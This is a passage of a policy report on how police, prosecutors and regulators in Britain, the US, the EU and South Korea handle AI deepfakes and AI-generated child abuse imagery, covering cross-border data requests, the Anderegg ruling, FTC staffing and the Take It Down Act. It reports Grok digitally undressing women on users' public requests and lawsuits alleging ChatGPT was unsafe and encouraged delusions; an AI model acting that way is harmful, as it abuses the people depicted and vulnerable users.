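Police forces also have trouble buying tools. According to UK Parliament, police representatives told peers that they were still working out which digital forensics tools were available and how to deal with deepfakes. Morris said that forces often develop tools without knowing that another force has already done so. Testing detectors once for all 43 forces would avoid much of this duplication, and the Home Office framework could provide a common method. The witnesses disagreed about whether to create a national institute to coordinate research. Morris supported it, but Rick feared bureaucracy and Moore saw little immediate benefit.

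When police have the suspect's devices, trained people matter more. The Nelson investigators coped with unfamiliar software because they knew how to look for evidence and whom to ask for help. Other forces can use what those investigators learned only if their own examiners have time, and many forces already have a backlog of devices to examine.

Good tools can also make less experienced officers more effective when the underlying science is sound. Rick said that charge rates in Operation Atlas, a Metropolitan Police project on stalking and harassment, rose from about 6% to at least 55% after officers got tools for analysing phone data. His company sells one of those tools, and he did not say how much of the rise came from other changes in the operation. Phone records have a known format, whereas the next image generator may leave traces that existing detectors were not built to find. Until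 detectors can handle new generators, police should assume that a child in a realistic image is real unless they have other evidence that the child is not.

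## Are prosecutors short of skills, or of law and evidence?

A detective who can prove that a picture is fake still has to find out who made it, and a prosecutor then needs an offence that covers what that person did. The women whose photos Grok users digitally undressed around New Year 2026 faced both problems.

### The Grok cases in Britain

The offence of creating an intimate deepfake took effect on 6 February, too late to cover the main wave of Grok images. The government had made the necessary regulations only on 15 January, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). For earlier images, prosecutors can use the older offence of sharing intimate deepfakes, but in many cases a user publicly asked Grok for the picture and Grok's own account posted it. Prosecutors would then have to argue that the user had also shared it.

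Detectives may have received few of these cases at first. Greater Manchester Police (2026) searched its records of sexual offences between 1 December 2025 and 13 January 2026 for the keyword "AI" and found nothing relating to Grok or X. The search would have missed cases that officers had recorded as a "deepfake" or filed under harassment. Inexperience with AI cases is unlikely to explain the result, because the same force caught Hugh Nelson.

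RUSI argues that recorded crime is a poor measure of how much abuse of women now involves technology. It also suggests that police forces have digital skills but do not routinely use them to investigate this abuse.

The cases that IBTimes UK covered reached detectives before they stalled, but they are too few to show how often anonymity, borders or an unanswered request stops an investigation. According to an article in the Law Gazette, identifying someone who generates an image in private is likely to be especially difficult. Police would need user identifiers, prompt histories and IP addresses, and overseas companies hold most of this data.

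### Getting account data from a foreign company

Suppose police in Leeds want to identify an anonymous X user. They first ask X to preserve its records, because it may otherwise delete them. Then they ask for account details such as an email address, a phone number and the IP addresses the user logged in from. If an IP address belongs to a British internet provider, they can get the customer's name from that provider.

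American law lets a company give basic account details to foreign police but does not force it to. The rules for private messages and other content are stricter. Britain has traditionally had to ask the US Justice Department to obtain an American court order. A review group appointed by President Obama estimated in 2013 that these requests took about ten months on average.

An agreement between Britain and the United States has offered a faster way to get data from American companies since October 2022. Under the Crime (Overseas Production Orders) Act 2019, a British judge can order an American company to hand over data directly.

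| Route for British police | What they can get | Main limit | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Account details | The company can refuse | Up to the company |
| Mutual legal assistance | Account details and content | An American court must approve | About 10 months on average (2013 estimate) |
| Overseas production order | Account details and content | The offence must carry at least three years as its maximum sentence | Normally a 7-day deadline |

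Deepfakes of children meet the three-year threshold because making an indecent image of a child carries up to ten years in prison. Sharing an intimate image of an adult carries at most two, so it doesn't qualify unless the facts also support a more serious charge such as blackmail. A detective could therefore get a suspect's messages within a week or two in a child abuse case but wait most of a year in an adult one. The agreement also bars British orders that target people in the United States, so police still need the slower route for an American suspect.

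Trained staff help because they can request the right records before they disappear. But training can't make the power to obtain those records available when an offence carries a maximum sentence of two years and the threshold is three. Most EU countries gained a comparable power in August 2026, with a normal deadline of ten days, but Britain is outside that scheme.

American police have had more success with Grok cases that involve children. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) describes arrests over CSAM made with Grok, some after X reported the user to NCMEC. An adult victim, by contrast, has to start the case herself. But companies' cooperation is disputed even in child abuse cases. IBTimes UK's *Man Dies by Suicide After Using Grok AI* (2026) reports on a US lawsuit alleging that a man used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images of his stepdaughter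 and that xAI failed to provide key evidence.

### How many Americans have been prosecuted?

In October 2024, Reuters' *US prosecutors see rising threat of AI-generated child sex abuse imagery* (2024) counted two federal cases that year against people accused of using generative AI to make explicit images of children. By April 2026, NBC News had found 36 prosecutions involving AI material in 22 states, according to DigiconAsia's *Investigative newspaper finds generative AI deepfakes are overwhelming detection systems* (2026). The two counts cover different things, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

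Thirty-seven states had banned AI-generated CSAM by then, so at least 15 of them had no prosecution in NBC's count. Many of the bans were recent, and cases take time to reach court.

The number of prosecutions is small compared with the number of tips. NCMEC received over 7,000 reports in 2025 about users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM. If 23% of them concerned people in the United States, as with CyberTipline reports overall, there were about 1,600 US reports. Several reports can concern one person, and journalists will have missed some prosecutions, but these factors probably don't explain the whole gap.

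Some of the gap exists because prosecutors can bring an easier charge. Prosecutors in Boone County, Kentucky, did not charge a man named Chambers over AI-generated and anime images of child abuse, which his lawyer said were legal. The judge admitted some of the images as evidence anyway, and Chambers pleaded guilty six weeks later, WCPO reported. A count of charges over AI images would omit this case, even though the images may have contributed to the plea.

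Elsewhere, the law prevented prosecution. Erik Nasarenko, the district attorney of Ventura County, California, told ABC News in *AI-generated child sexual abuse images are spreading* that his office could not prosecute eight cases involving AI-generated material. California law at the time required proof that an image showed a real child. Nasarenko pushed for a change to the law, and the governor signed it in September 2024. The change removed the need for a technical proof that the office could not provide in these cases, and hiring more forensic examiners might not have helped.

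All of these figures understate how often anonymity prevents a prosecution, because they cover only prosecuted cases, in which police had already identified a suspect.

### *United States v. Anderegg*

The Constitution limits how far American legislatures can remove the need for proof. The main test of this limit so far is the case of Steven Anderegg, a software engineer charged in Wisconsin. LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces the appeals court's opinion.

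The investigation itself went well. In October 2023 Meta told the CyberTipline that an Instagram user had sent a child what looked like AI-generated abuse images and explained how he made them with Stable Diffusion, an image model that people can run on their own computers. Police linked the account to Anderegg and searched his home and devices. The government alleges that he added components that let the model depict genitals, then used "negative prompts" to keep adults out of the pictures.

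Prosecutors charged him with producing and distributing obscene images of minors, sending them to a child under 16, and possessing them. They concede that the images show no real child and cannot be linked to one. Anderegg argued that the Constitution protected his possession of the images at home. The answer depends on four Supreme Court decisions:

- *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969): the government cannot punish people merely for having obscene material at home.
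- *New York v. Ferber* (1982): sexual images of real children have no constitutional protection, obscene or not, because making them abuses a child and circulating them adds to the harm.
- *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990): a state can therefore ban people from having such images at home, to protect the victims and shrink the market.
- *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002): this reasoning does not extend to images made without a real child.

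The government can prosecute someone for distributing obscene images made without a real child, as it can with other obscenity. But the exception in *Osborne* does not cover possessing them at home, because there is no child victim to protect. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge for that reason, and on 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, agreed. The other three charges remain.

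The government had argued that such images help offenders to groom children and make abuse seem normal. It also said that a ban would reduce demand for real abuse images and solve the problem of telling real images from fake ones. That last argument is about technical capacity, because if an expert cannot say whether a child is real, banning both kinds of image means the prosecutor does not have to prove that the child is. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2002, holding that the government may not ban protected speech as a means of banning unprotected speech. The appeals judges had "some concerns" about where the precedents draw the line, given how realistic the images have become, but held that only the Supreme Court could move it. One judge wrote separately that courts would benefit from new guidance, according to Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026).

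A trial court in Ohio took a different view. It refused to dismiss the indictment of Cody Prater, a convicted sex offender who had also challenged his indictment on constitutional grounds. A jury then convicted him of receiving and possessing both real and AI-generated abuse images, according to the US Department of Justice's *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses*. The *Anderegg* ruling does not bind courts in Ohio, which is outside the Seventh Circuit.

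The problem mostly goes away when an image shows a real child. The Supreme Court noted in 2002 that altered photographs of real children harm those children's interests, although it did not rule on such images. *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) treats faked pornographic images of teenage girls as unprotected speech. The Star Tribune's *AI-generated images depicting child sexual abuse turning up* reported that federal prosecutors in Minnesota charged William Haslach, a school recess monitor, with using AI to turn photographs he had discreetly taken of pupils into abuse images. An examiner who finds the source photograph helps to identify a victim and strengthens the prosecutor's case. Forensic skill may therefore be more useful to American prosecutors than to British ones, who can bring charges whether or not the image shows a real child.

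### New offences and seized websites

Congress created a federal offence for adult victims as well. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images without consent, whether real or AI-made, and this part took effect on 19 May 2025, according to Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*. (The Act's duties on platforms came a year later.)

The first guilty plea followed in April 2026. James Strahler, a 37-year-old from Ohio, had used dozens of AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone to create over 700 illicit images for a website dedicated to CSAM, according to Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026). He also admitted cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child abuse. Eleven months was long enough for federal investigators and prosecutors to bring a complicated case to a plea. But the plea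 does not show how many cases would have failed without the new Act, because prosecutors could have brought the cyberstalking and obscenity charges anyway.

In September 2026 the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced the seizure of websites that hosted celebrity deepfakes (CBS News' *Manhattan district attorney announces AI crackdown with seizure of deepfake websites*). In a typical website seizure, a court orders the company that controls the site's web address to redirect that address. Prosecutors can therefore take down a site whose owner is abroad or unknown, although the owner can often reopen it at another address. The Manhattan office is a poor guide to what other local prosecutors could do, because it has its own digital forensics laboratory, which cost about $10 million.

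Victims can also sue the makers of the tools. NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, describes a case brought by a 16-year-old girl who says classmates used an "undressing" service on photographs of her at 14. Anonymity is less of a problem in schools, where the victim often knows who did it.

### How skilled are the prosecutors?

Nobody has measured how often prosecutors in Britain or the United States drop AI cases because they lack technical skill. The charity Refuge calls conviction rates for sharing intimate images "woefully low" and wants specialist training for both prosecutors and police. Its figures do not show whether prosecutors misjudged cases or the police never obtained the evidence.

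The closest British evidence is older and concerns disclosure, the duty to give the defence any material that might help it. When the evidence includes phones, this can mean reading tens of thousands of messages. After several rape trials collapsed because police or prosecutors had disclosed phone messages late, the Crown Prosecution Service reviewed more than 3,600 cases of rape and serious sexual assault in 2018. It had stopped only 47 of them, about 1.3%, amid concerns about disclosure. A lack of time to read the messages could explain those cases just as well as a lack of skill could.

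Individual cases suggest that specialist prosecutors can handle AI cases. The prosecutors in the Nelson case worked out with police how to classify an unfamiliar kind of image. In the US Justice Department's child exploitation section, forensic analysts work alongside the lawyers. But these offices get the hardest cases, and a prosecutor in a small county may never have seen a model file. To find out how much this difference in experience matters, a researcher could ask independent specialists whether each case in a sample of abandoned cases was ready to charge.

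### South Korea after 2024

South Korea changed its laws, police powers and tools for dealing with deepfakes within about 15 months. Police started using their own detection software in March 2024. That August, the public learned of groups on the messaging app Telegram in which members, many of them teenagers, shared sexual deepfakes of classmates, teachers and others they knew. On 26 September parliament raised the maximum sentence for making sexual deepfakes to seven years and made it a crime to possess or watch them. Police could already work undercover in cases with child victims, and in June 2025 they gained the power to do so in cases with adult victims.

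The National Police Agency recorded 156 deepfake sex crimes in 2021, 160 in 2022, 180 in 2023 and 1,202 in 2024. In the 12 months to October 2025 it recorded 1,553. Police caught about 120 suspects in 2023 and 682 in 2024, of whom 548 were teenagers.

Heavier penalties cannot have caused most of the rise, because police had already received 812 of the 2024 cases by 25 September, the day before parliament voted. Undercover work in cases with adult victims came too late to affect that year. Publicity and a police crackdown fit the dates better. Publicity probably persuaded many victims to come forward, and the seven-month crackdown began on 28 August.

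The rise in arrests is harder to explain. Telegram, which had long ignored Korean police, began giving them user data that October, which supports the view that access to evidence matters most. But the crackdown also put more officers on these cases, and a victim's classmate is easier to trace than a stranger abroad. The number of suspects caught per recorded case fell from about 0.67 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2024, although police may have solved some of the 2024 cases in 2025. Every change applied nationwide, so researchers can't compare regions with and without the new powers or tools.

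## Can regulators check the companies they supervise?

Anonymous users and suspects abroad hinder regulators less than they hinder the police, because regulators investigate the company. But the company holds most of the evidence, so the regulator needs people who can tell whether its account is true. In the United States, much of this work falls to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law.

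### What the 48-hour rule makes the FTC check

On 19 May 2026, the FTC began enforcing the Take It Down Act's duties for platforms (FTC, 2026). A platform must give people a way to request the removal of intimate images shared without their consent, including AI-made ones. It must remove the image, and any identical copies it knows about, within 48 hours of a valid request. If a platform fails to do so, victims can report it on a website the FTC launched when enforcement began.

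Suppose a student finds a deepfake of herself on a forum and asks the forum at noon on Monday to remove it. At noon on Wednesday it is still there, so she complains to the FTC. The table lists what FTC staff may have to establish.

| Question | How staff can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the Act cover the forum? | Look at what the service mainly does |
| Does it have a removal process? | Visit the site and try to find one |
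| Was her request valid? | Read it and check that it has the required details |
| Did the forum miss the deadline? | Compare when it received the request with when it removed the image |
| Did it try hard enough to remove copies? | Examine its search tools and records, and find out which copies it knew about |

Staff can usually answer the first two questions with a web browser. The student's emails and screenshots may settle whether the forum missed the deadline, although the forum's logs would be better evidence.

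A platform's handling of copies is harder to check. The National Law Review says a platform must make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove known copies. Hash matching finds exact duplicates almost instantly, but a cropped or recompressed copy is no longer identical. Someone with engineering experience would have to judge what a forum of that size could reasonably have done. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology consultancy, expects the FTC's first enforcement action to settle what "reasonable efforts" means.

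The FTC could also face disputes over which services the Act covers, and more engineers would not resolve them. The Act applies to services that "primarily" provide a forum for content from users, and the privacy association IAPP considers it unclear how broadly the FTC will interpret "service". A "nudify" site, which uses AI to undress people in photographs, could argue that it is a tool rather than a forum if it shows each picture only to the user who asked for it.

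### Letters, but apparently no lawsuit

Shortly before the TAKE IT DOWN Act's compliance deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, reminding them of their duties. The FTC then sent warning letters to 12 nudify sites (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply*, 2026). The sites appeared to have no way for victims to request removal (Digital Watch, *FTC targets nudify tools over TAKE IT DOWN Act compliance*), which is the easiest breach for staff to spot.

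The FTC told the sites that its letters were not a formal finding that they had broken the law, but it warned of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. If each ignored request counted as one violation, a site that ignored 100 could owe up to about $5.3 million.

The FTC does not appear to have sued any platform over the removal duty by mid-October 2026. In September it was still explaining to victims how to complain, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The lack of lawsuits could mean that most platforms comply, that few victims know they can complain, or that investigations are still under way. Figures on how many people complained, and how many of their images then came down, would help distinguish these explanations.

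The FTC also depends on victims to start many cases. When a reporter asked at the end of March about Grok's undressing of real people, commissioner Mark Meador said the FTC would have to wait for complaints once the duty took effect, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC’s AI portfolio is about to get bigger* (2026). A woman who doesn't know that a deepfake of her exists cannot complain. But staff can check whether companies have a removal process without waiting for a complaint, and the FTC told the nudify sites that it was monitoring the market.

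Prosecutors enforce the criminal part of the Take It Down Act separately and have moved faster. James Strahler, who pleaded guilty in April, received 15 years in prison in the first sentencing under the Act (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*).

The FTC was still bringing ordinary fraud cases. In October it sued a company for allegedly misleading victims of sextortion, in which criminals threaten to share intimate images, into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks (FTC, 2026). A federal court temporarily halted the company's activities.

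### A smaller agency with another law to enforce

The FTC's staff fell by 94, from about 1,315 at the start of the fiscal year in October 2024 to 1,221, according to Ferguson (2025), in *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission*. Some trade press reports greatly exaggerated the loss by giving the number of remaining staff as the number lost. CyberScoop reported in May 2025 that the agency had lost 1,221 full-time employees since the previous year, and Biometric Update's *FTC chief warns deepfake takedown law requires urgent infrastructure overhaul* gave the same number.

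More people left over the summer. About 250 employees left in the year to September 2025, nearly double the usual number, according to the FTC Office of Inspector General's *FY 2025 Report on the FTC’s Top Management and Performance Challenges* (2026). Subtracting them from 1,315 leaves about 1,065, plus any recruits. The FTC hired only three attorneys between the change of administration in January and the end of September.

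The approved staffing for 2026 comes from the National Law Review's *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027* (2026), and the request for 2027 comes from the FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. The other figures below come from the FTC's record of its budgets and staffing. A full-time equivalent is one full-time job for a year, so the 2025 figure averages the months before and after people left.

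| Fiscal year | Budget | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $310 million | 1,101 |
| 2024 | $425.7 million | 1,292 |
| 2025 | $425.7 million | 1,225 |
| 2026 | $383.6 million | 1,100 approved |
| 2027 | $426.7 million requested | 1,183 requested |

Congress told the FTC to spend at least $10 million of its 2026 budget on the Take It Down Act. The agency estimated that it would need that amount for a reporting system, procedures designed around victims and trained staff. The requirement leaves at most $373.6 million for everything else, 12% less than in 2025. The inspector general warned that the FTC would also need long-term investment in staff and infrastructure.

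The FTC has to spend part of the money on handling evidence safely. Complaints may involve CSAM, and Ferguson told Congress in 2025 that he would need a separate system to keep such material away from the agency's other data. The FTC also lacked the infrastructure to store and search large amounts of evidence, so it paid outside companies to do much of this work.

In April 2026, a month before enforcement began, the FTC was still working on security for victims' data and looking for people with relevant skills, according to its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The complaints website opened on time, which helps victims report platforms, but the FTC still needs investigators to follow up on their reports.

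Ferguson said he had "no doubt" that 1,100 employees were enough, as Godoy reported for Reuters. The FTC had between 1,100 and 1,160 full-time equivalents throughout the 2010s, which gives his claim some support. He also argued that the budget could not sustain the hiring surge that followed, a point Bloomberg Government's *FTC Chair Says He Wants to Reduce Agency Staffing Levels by 15%* (2025) also reports. But the agency did not have to enforce the Take It Down Act in the 2010s, and its 2027 budget request would raise staffing above 1,100 again.

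It is unclear how much of any increase would go towards checking platforms. Ferguson told MLex (2026) that he needed the money for expensive lawsuits and to hire antitrust economists, lawyers and paralegals. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* had proposed cutting consumer protection from 583 posts to 551, and the 2027 request put the number back at 583. By February 2026 the agency was bringing in 15 attorneys, 10 paralegals and seven statisticians. Statisticians can help analyse a platform's records, but none of these job titles suggests expertise in how content-matching systems work.

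The cuts affected some teams more than others. The privacy division lost only four of its 48 full-time staff between mid-January and August 2025, according to *FTC's privacy division saw less reduction than average from Trump personnel cuts* (Hughes, 2025). The FTC also has an Office of Technology, although the agency's *Organization Chart* (2025) listed only an acting head that December. Ferguson planned to expand a pilot that brought more technical work in-house, and the agency won a $14.6 million federal grant for a data analysis system.

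Legal limits can matter more than technical capacity. The FTC settled a case against the operator of a pornography site that had failed to block thousands of videos and photos, including CSAM and images shared without consent. The FTC could not obtain money for the victims because it could not put a dollar figure on their losses. The Take It Down Act allows penalties without such a figure, but they punish the platform and do not compensate the victim.

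### Who enforces the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives regulators a much broader job than checking a removal deadline. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, describes how the Act divides the work:

- A market surveillance authority in each member state checks AI systems that are already on sale. It can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines.
- A notifying authority, also national, approves the organisations that assess high-risk systems before sale. It does not assess the systems itself.
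- The European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

The EU AI Act treats software that filters job applications as high-risk. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) explains that no public authority has to approve such a product before it goes on sale. The company selling it must assess it against requirements such as accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity, then declare that it complies and add the CE mark found on many European goods.

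If the market surveillance authority later investigates, it starts with the company's technical file. The authority's staff have to judge whether the company tested the software on suitable applicants, and whether the recruiter who is supposed to oversee the software could notice a mistake. A lawyer can check that the file contains a test report, but may not be able to tell whether the test was well designed.

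Many EU governments were slow to name who would do this work. Member states had to designate their authorities and a single point of contact by 2 August 2025. Seven months later, the Commission's list had contact points for eight of the 27. This is weak evidence about technical capacity, because naming an office is a political decision that doesn't require technical staff. Some of the missing countries may have had a capable regulator awaiting formal appointment, and some of the eight may have named an office with few specialists.

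EU lawmakers reached a deal on 7 May 2026 to amend the Act, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. The deal moves the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems, which gives authorities 16 more months to prepare, and to August 2028 for others, which gives them 12 more months.

The delay postpones investigations more than hiring, because specialists have to be recruited and trained beforehand. An authority that needs a year to do this has to begin by the end of 2026 to be ready for December 2027. Some governments may put off the expense because of the delay. Authorities also need some staff now, because the Act's bans on certain uses of AI already apply.

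The amendments the Commission originally proposed would also have moved some of the hardest cases from national authorities to the AI Office. The Office would have supervised AI systems built into very large online platforms, and systems whose developer also made the general-purpose model they run on. Grok on X would probably have qualified on both grounds. A small country would then have needed fewer people who could investigate a large AI company, but it would still have had to check recruitment software and other products.

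National authorities also need the same specialists to run regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under official supervision before selling them. The Act as adopted required each member state to set one up by 2 August 2026. Regulators can learn from sandboxes how new products work, but Ahern notes that they take a lot of staff time and directly help only the few companies that take part. About 70% of member states ran sandboxes for financial technology in 2024. Ahern suggests that a lack of expertise, people or money may explain why some of the others did not.

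### Ofcom had more time

Britain gave Ofcom longer to prepare than the United States gave the FTC. The government chose Ofcom as the online safety regulator in 2020, about three years before the Online Safety Act passed, and the first main duties took effect in March 2025. Ofcom could therefore recruit before it had many rules to enforce. The Act also lets it charge fees to large online companies, so its online safety work does not compete each year with other public spending. The FTC had one year between the signing of the Take It Down Act and the start of enforcement, and its total budget fell during that time.

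In November 2025 Ofcom fined Itai Tech, which ran a nudify site, £50,000 for not having age checks. Its £700,000 fine in September 2026 was for the same failure. Staff can see this kind of breach by opening the site, much as the FTC's staff could see that the 12 sites had no removal process.

The investigation into X is harder because Ofcom has to decide whether the company's systems protected people well enough. It cannot judge this only by finding a few illegal images or by checking how quickly X removed them. Ofcom's staff were testing X and Grok themselves within two months of opening the case, which suggests they had useful technical skills. Even so, Ofcom had not reached a provisional decision after nine months.

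Another European Commission investigation into X took longer. Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026) describe it in *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*. The Commission opened formal proceedings in December 2023 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. It demanded more information, ordered X to preserve internal documents and sought access to the interfaces through which software can retrieve X's data. Two years after opening proceedings, it fined X €120 million for misleading account verification and for failings in its advertising records and researchers' access to data. Parts of the investigation remained open after the fine, and X has challenged the decision in court.

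If Ofcom took as long, it would decide the Grok case around the start of 2028. Both regulators had specialist staff and strong legal powers, so staff and powers together were not enough to produce a quick decision. But the cases do not show how long the investigations would have taken with fewer specialists. X could also have slowed either investigation by answering questions late or incompletely.

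Regulators can also change what companies do without imposing a fine. Ofcom did so with X's age checks, and the Commission obtained binding commitments from TikTok. Regulators can get results like these sooner if their staff find a specific fault that a company can fix.

### State attorneys general

American state attorneys general can act without waiting for Congress or the FTC, using general consumer protection laws that forbid companies from misleading customers. Eight of them sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida did in June, according to Tech Policy Press. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

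A claim that a company misled people can be easier to prove than a claim that its model is defective. Lawyers can obtain internal emails and test results through the court and compare them with the company's public promises. They still need someone who understands the tests. If they also have to prove that a chatbot encouraged a person's delusions, they need experts in psychology as well as AI.

State offices often get technical help by investigating a company together, so that one office's specialist can support all of them. They also hire private law firms, sometimes for a share of any money recovered, and pay expert witnesses. Some checks need little engineering knowledge. Before it sued Meta, for example, New Mexico had investigators set up decoy accounts in the names of invented children to see what strangers would send them.

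Expert witnesses are a heavy expense even for the FTC, whose inspector general has listed them among the agency's main management challenges since 2018. One solution is to use staff experts, as the FTC's competition bureau did in 18 cases between 2022 and 2025. That works best for an agency with a steady flow of similar cases. A state that sues an AI company once every few years would struggle to keep such an expert busy.

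The FTC and the states can also make up for gaps in each other's powers. In 2021, the Supreme Court limited the FTC's ability to recover money for consumers, and the FTC has since worked with states whose laws still allow it. In a case that the FTC and Maryland brought against a group of car dealers, customers may be able to reclaim part of more than $75 million in charges, and the state will handle the payments.

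Winning a case can create more technical work. TikTok agreed to pay Alabama at least $100 million and to introduce usage limits and age verification, according to Law360's *TikTok To Pay At Least $100M, Curb Teen Use In Alabama Deal*. Someone has to test whether 14-year-olds can get past the age check, and test it again when the company changes the app. The claims were about social media's harm to children, not AI, but a settlement with an AI company would raise the same difficulty.

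### Do stronger powers go with more effective governments?

Most evidence about regulators comes from individual cases, but Abbas and colleagues looked for patterns across 409 laws, policies and proposals from around the world on false or harmful online information, dating from 1995 to 2025. Many of the recent ones cover deepfakes and intimate images.

They scored the powers that these measures grant, giving five points for imprisonment, three for fines, two for removing content, and one each for ordering a correction and for basic coverage of the subject. They then compared the scores with the World Bank's measure of government effectiveness, which covers the general quality of public services and the civil service.

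The correlation between government effectiveness and the breadth of authorities' powers was about -0.03. Correlations run from -1 to 1, and a value near 0 means that two measures have no straight-line relationship. Government effectiveness accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation in powers, so countries with more effective governments did not tend to give their authorities broader or narrower powers. The correlation with the rule of law was about -0.26, so broad powers were slightly more common where the rule of law was weaker.

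Reading the law is not a good way to judge enforcement, because a country's civil service may be weaker or stronger than one would expect from its legal powers.

The comparison did not measure how many cases regulators won or how much harm they prevented, so the result does not show that powers are useless. Abbas and colleagues also had no consistent data on regulators' staff, budgets, technical expertise or caseloads, so it does not show that staffing makes no difference. Identical laws in two countries would get the same score even if one country hired 50 engineers and the other hired none.

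The scoring also suits some questions better than others. The power to imprison people counts as much as the powers to remove content and impose fines combined, so a country that jails people for spreading rumours can outscore one that places a well-designed duty on platforms. And a government can be effective overall but have nobody who understands AI.

The cases Abbas and colleagues describe suggest that how much a regulator can do depends on the type of duty it enforces. By July 2026, Singapore had issued 146 orders to correct alleged falsehoods under a 2019 law. In April 2026, Chinese regulators named three apps that had failed to label AI-generated content properly, a breach that staff can often detect by using the app. The EU's investigation of X required far more evidence about how the company's systems worked, and the first decision took two years.

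These examples come mostly from places that publish detailed records, so enforcement elsewhere may look rarer than it is. Abbas and colleagues want to add a measure of regulatory capacity to their data in 2027. The measure could include specialist units, staffing, funding and caseloads. Researchers could then compare countries whose regulators have similar powers but different numbers of specialists.

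## What happens to enforcement when money and staff move?

Comparing regulators across countries gives only a rough idea of what specialist staff achieve, because countries differ in so many ways. A sudden change inside one agency is a better test, since the laws and the offenders stay much the same. In January 2025, the new US administration began moving agents at Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) from cases such as online child abuse and drug smuggling to immigration enforcement.

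### What the inspector general counted

In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general published an audit of HSI's work against fentanyl. The audit is not about AI, but it shows in unusual detail what happened when trained investigators were moved to other work. The auditors worked from March 2025 to May 2026 (Alvarez, *Fentanyl investigations and seizures dropped during Trump’s immigration crackdown, federal watchdog says*) and interviewed more than 100 agents from 11 field offices (States Newsroom, *Fentanyl seizures plummeted as Trump administration shifted focus to immigration*, 2026).

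The audit's main figures compare fiscal year 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025, with the year before.

| Change | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Fentanyl hours down 31% | Time that HSI spent on fentanyl investigations, a fall of over 250,000 hours |
| New investigations down 24% | Fentanyl cases that HSI opened during the year, not its whole caseload |
| Seizures down 39% | Fentanyl that HSI seized, not the total for all US agencies |
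| Immigration hours up over 800% | Time that HSI spent on immigration enforcement, a rise of over 1.7 million hours |

It is unclear whether the 39% refers to the weight of the drugs or the number of seizures.

The yearly figures probably understate the change after January, because the first 16 weeks of the fiscal year came before President Trump took office. If fentanyl hours stayed at their 2024 level until then, they must have dropped by about 45% afterwards for the year's total to fall by 31%.

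The 1.7 million extra hours on immigration equal the work of about 850 full-time staff at 2,000 hours a year each. The hours lost from fentanyl work equal about 125 staff, so they can account for at most about 15% of the increase. HSI must have found the rest by cutting other work, adding staff or having people work longer.

### How much of the fall did the move cause?

The inspector general blamed the new priorities for the fall in hours agents spent on fentanyl, and the timing supports this. Those hours rose each year from 2022 to 2024 and fell only when HSI put immigration first. One office reported that about 99% of its work concerned immigration. Elsewhere, a drug team shrank from seven agents to two or three.

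The auditors also found that HSI's technology had limitations, that agents waited for money to buy information and drugs as evidence, and that HSI lacked independent authority to investigate fentanyl offences. They found that US Customs and Border Protection, whose officers search people and goods at the border, referred few cases to HSI and did so inconsistently. Problems like these can reduce an agency's results even when it has enough staff, but they can't easily explain a sudden fall in hours unless they became much worse in 2025.

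A drop in supply could explain more of the fall in seizures. Customs and Border Protection's fentanyl seizures fell by 45% over the same period, according to ABC7 Chicago's *DHS report finds immigration enforcement shift coincided with decline in fentanyl investigations* (2026). If less fentanyl was crossing the border, HSI would have found less even with all its agents in place, and border officers would have had fewer cases to refer.

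The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), however, seized 25% more fentanyl powder, which Hassan used to argue that the threat had not declined (Senator Maggie Hassan's office's *Senator Hassan Raises Alarm Bells Over ICE’s Neglect of Counter-Fentanyl Responsibilities* (2026)). The increase is some evidence against a general fall in supply, but a few very large seizures can change an agency's total, and the DEA reported several record seizures that year. The DEA had also lent agents to immigration work, so an agency can seize more drugs with fewer people looking for them.

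HSI opened about 10% more fentanyl investigations per hour worked than in the year before but seized about 12% less fentanyl. Agents may have had time to open cases but not to follow them to a large shipment. A fall in supply would also reduce seizures per hour, so the figures cannot separate the two causes.

These figures don't show how many more people used fentanyl or died from it. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the department had set no performance goals for its fentanyl work, which made progress hard to judge. The department told Alvarez that it began an action plan with milestones in fiscal year 2026. ICE, HSI's parent agency, agreed to review its staffing but gave itself until June 2027.

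### Fewer hours on child exploitation

New York Times reporters sued for HSI's internal records and found a similar change in its work on child exploitation. From February to April 2025, agents spent about 33% fewer hours on these cases than the average for the same months in earlier years, according to Nehamas, Keller and colleagues in *Homeland Security Missions Falter Amid Focus on Deportations*. It was the lowest total for those months in more than a decade.

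This figure covers three months, while the audit covers a year. People the reporters interviewed thought the hours had fallen further over the summer and autumn, but the records did not yet cover those months. The records also did not separate AI-generated material from other abuse.

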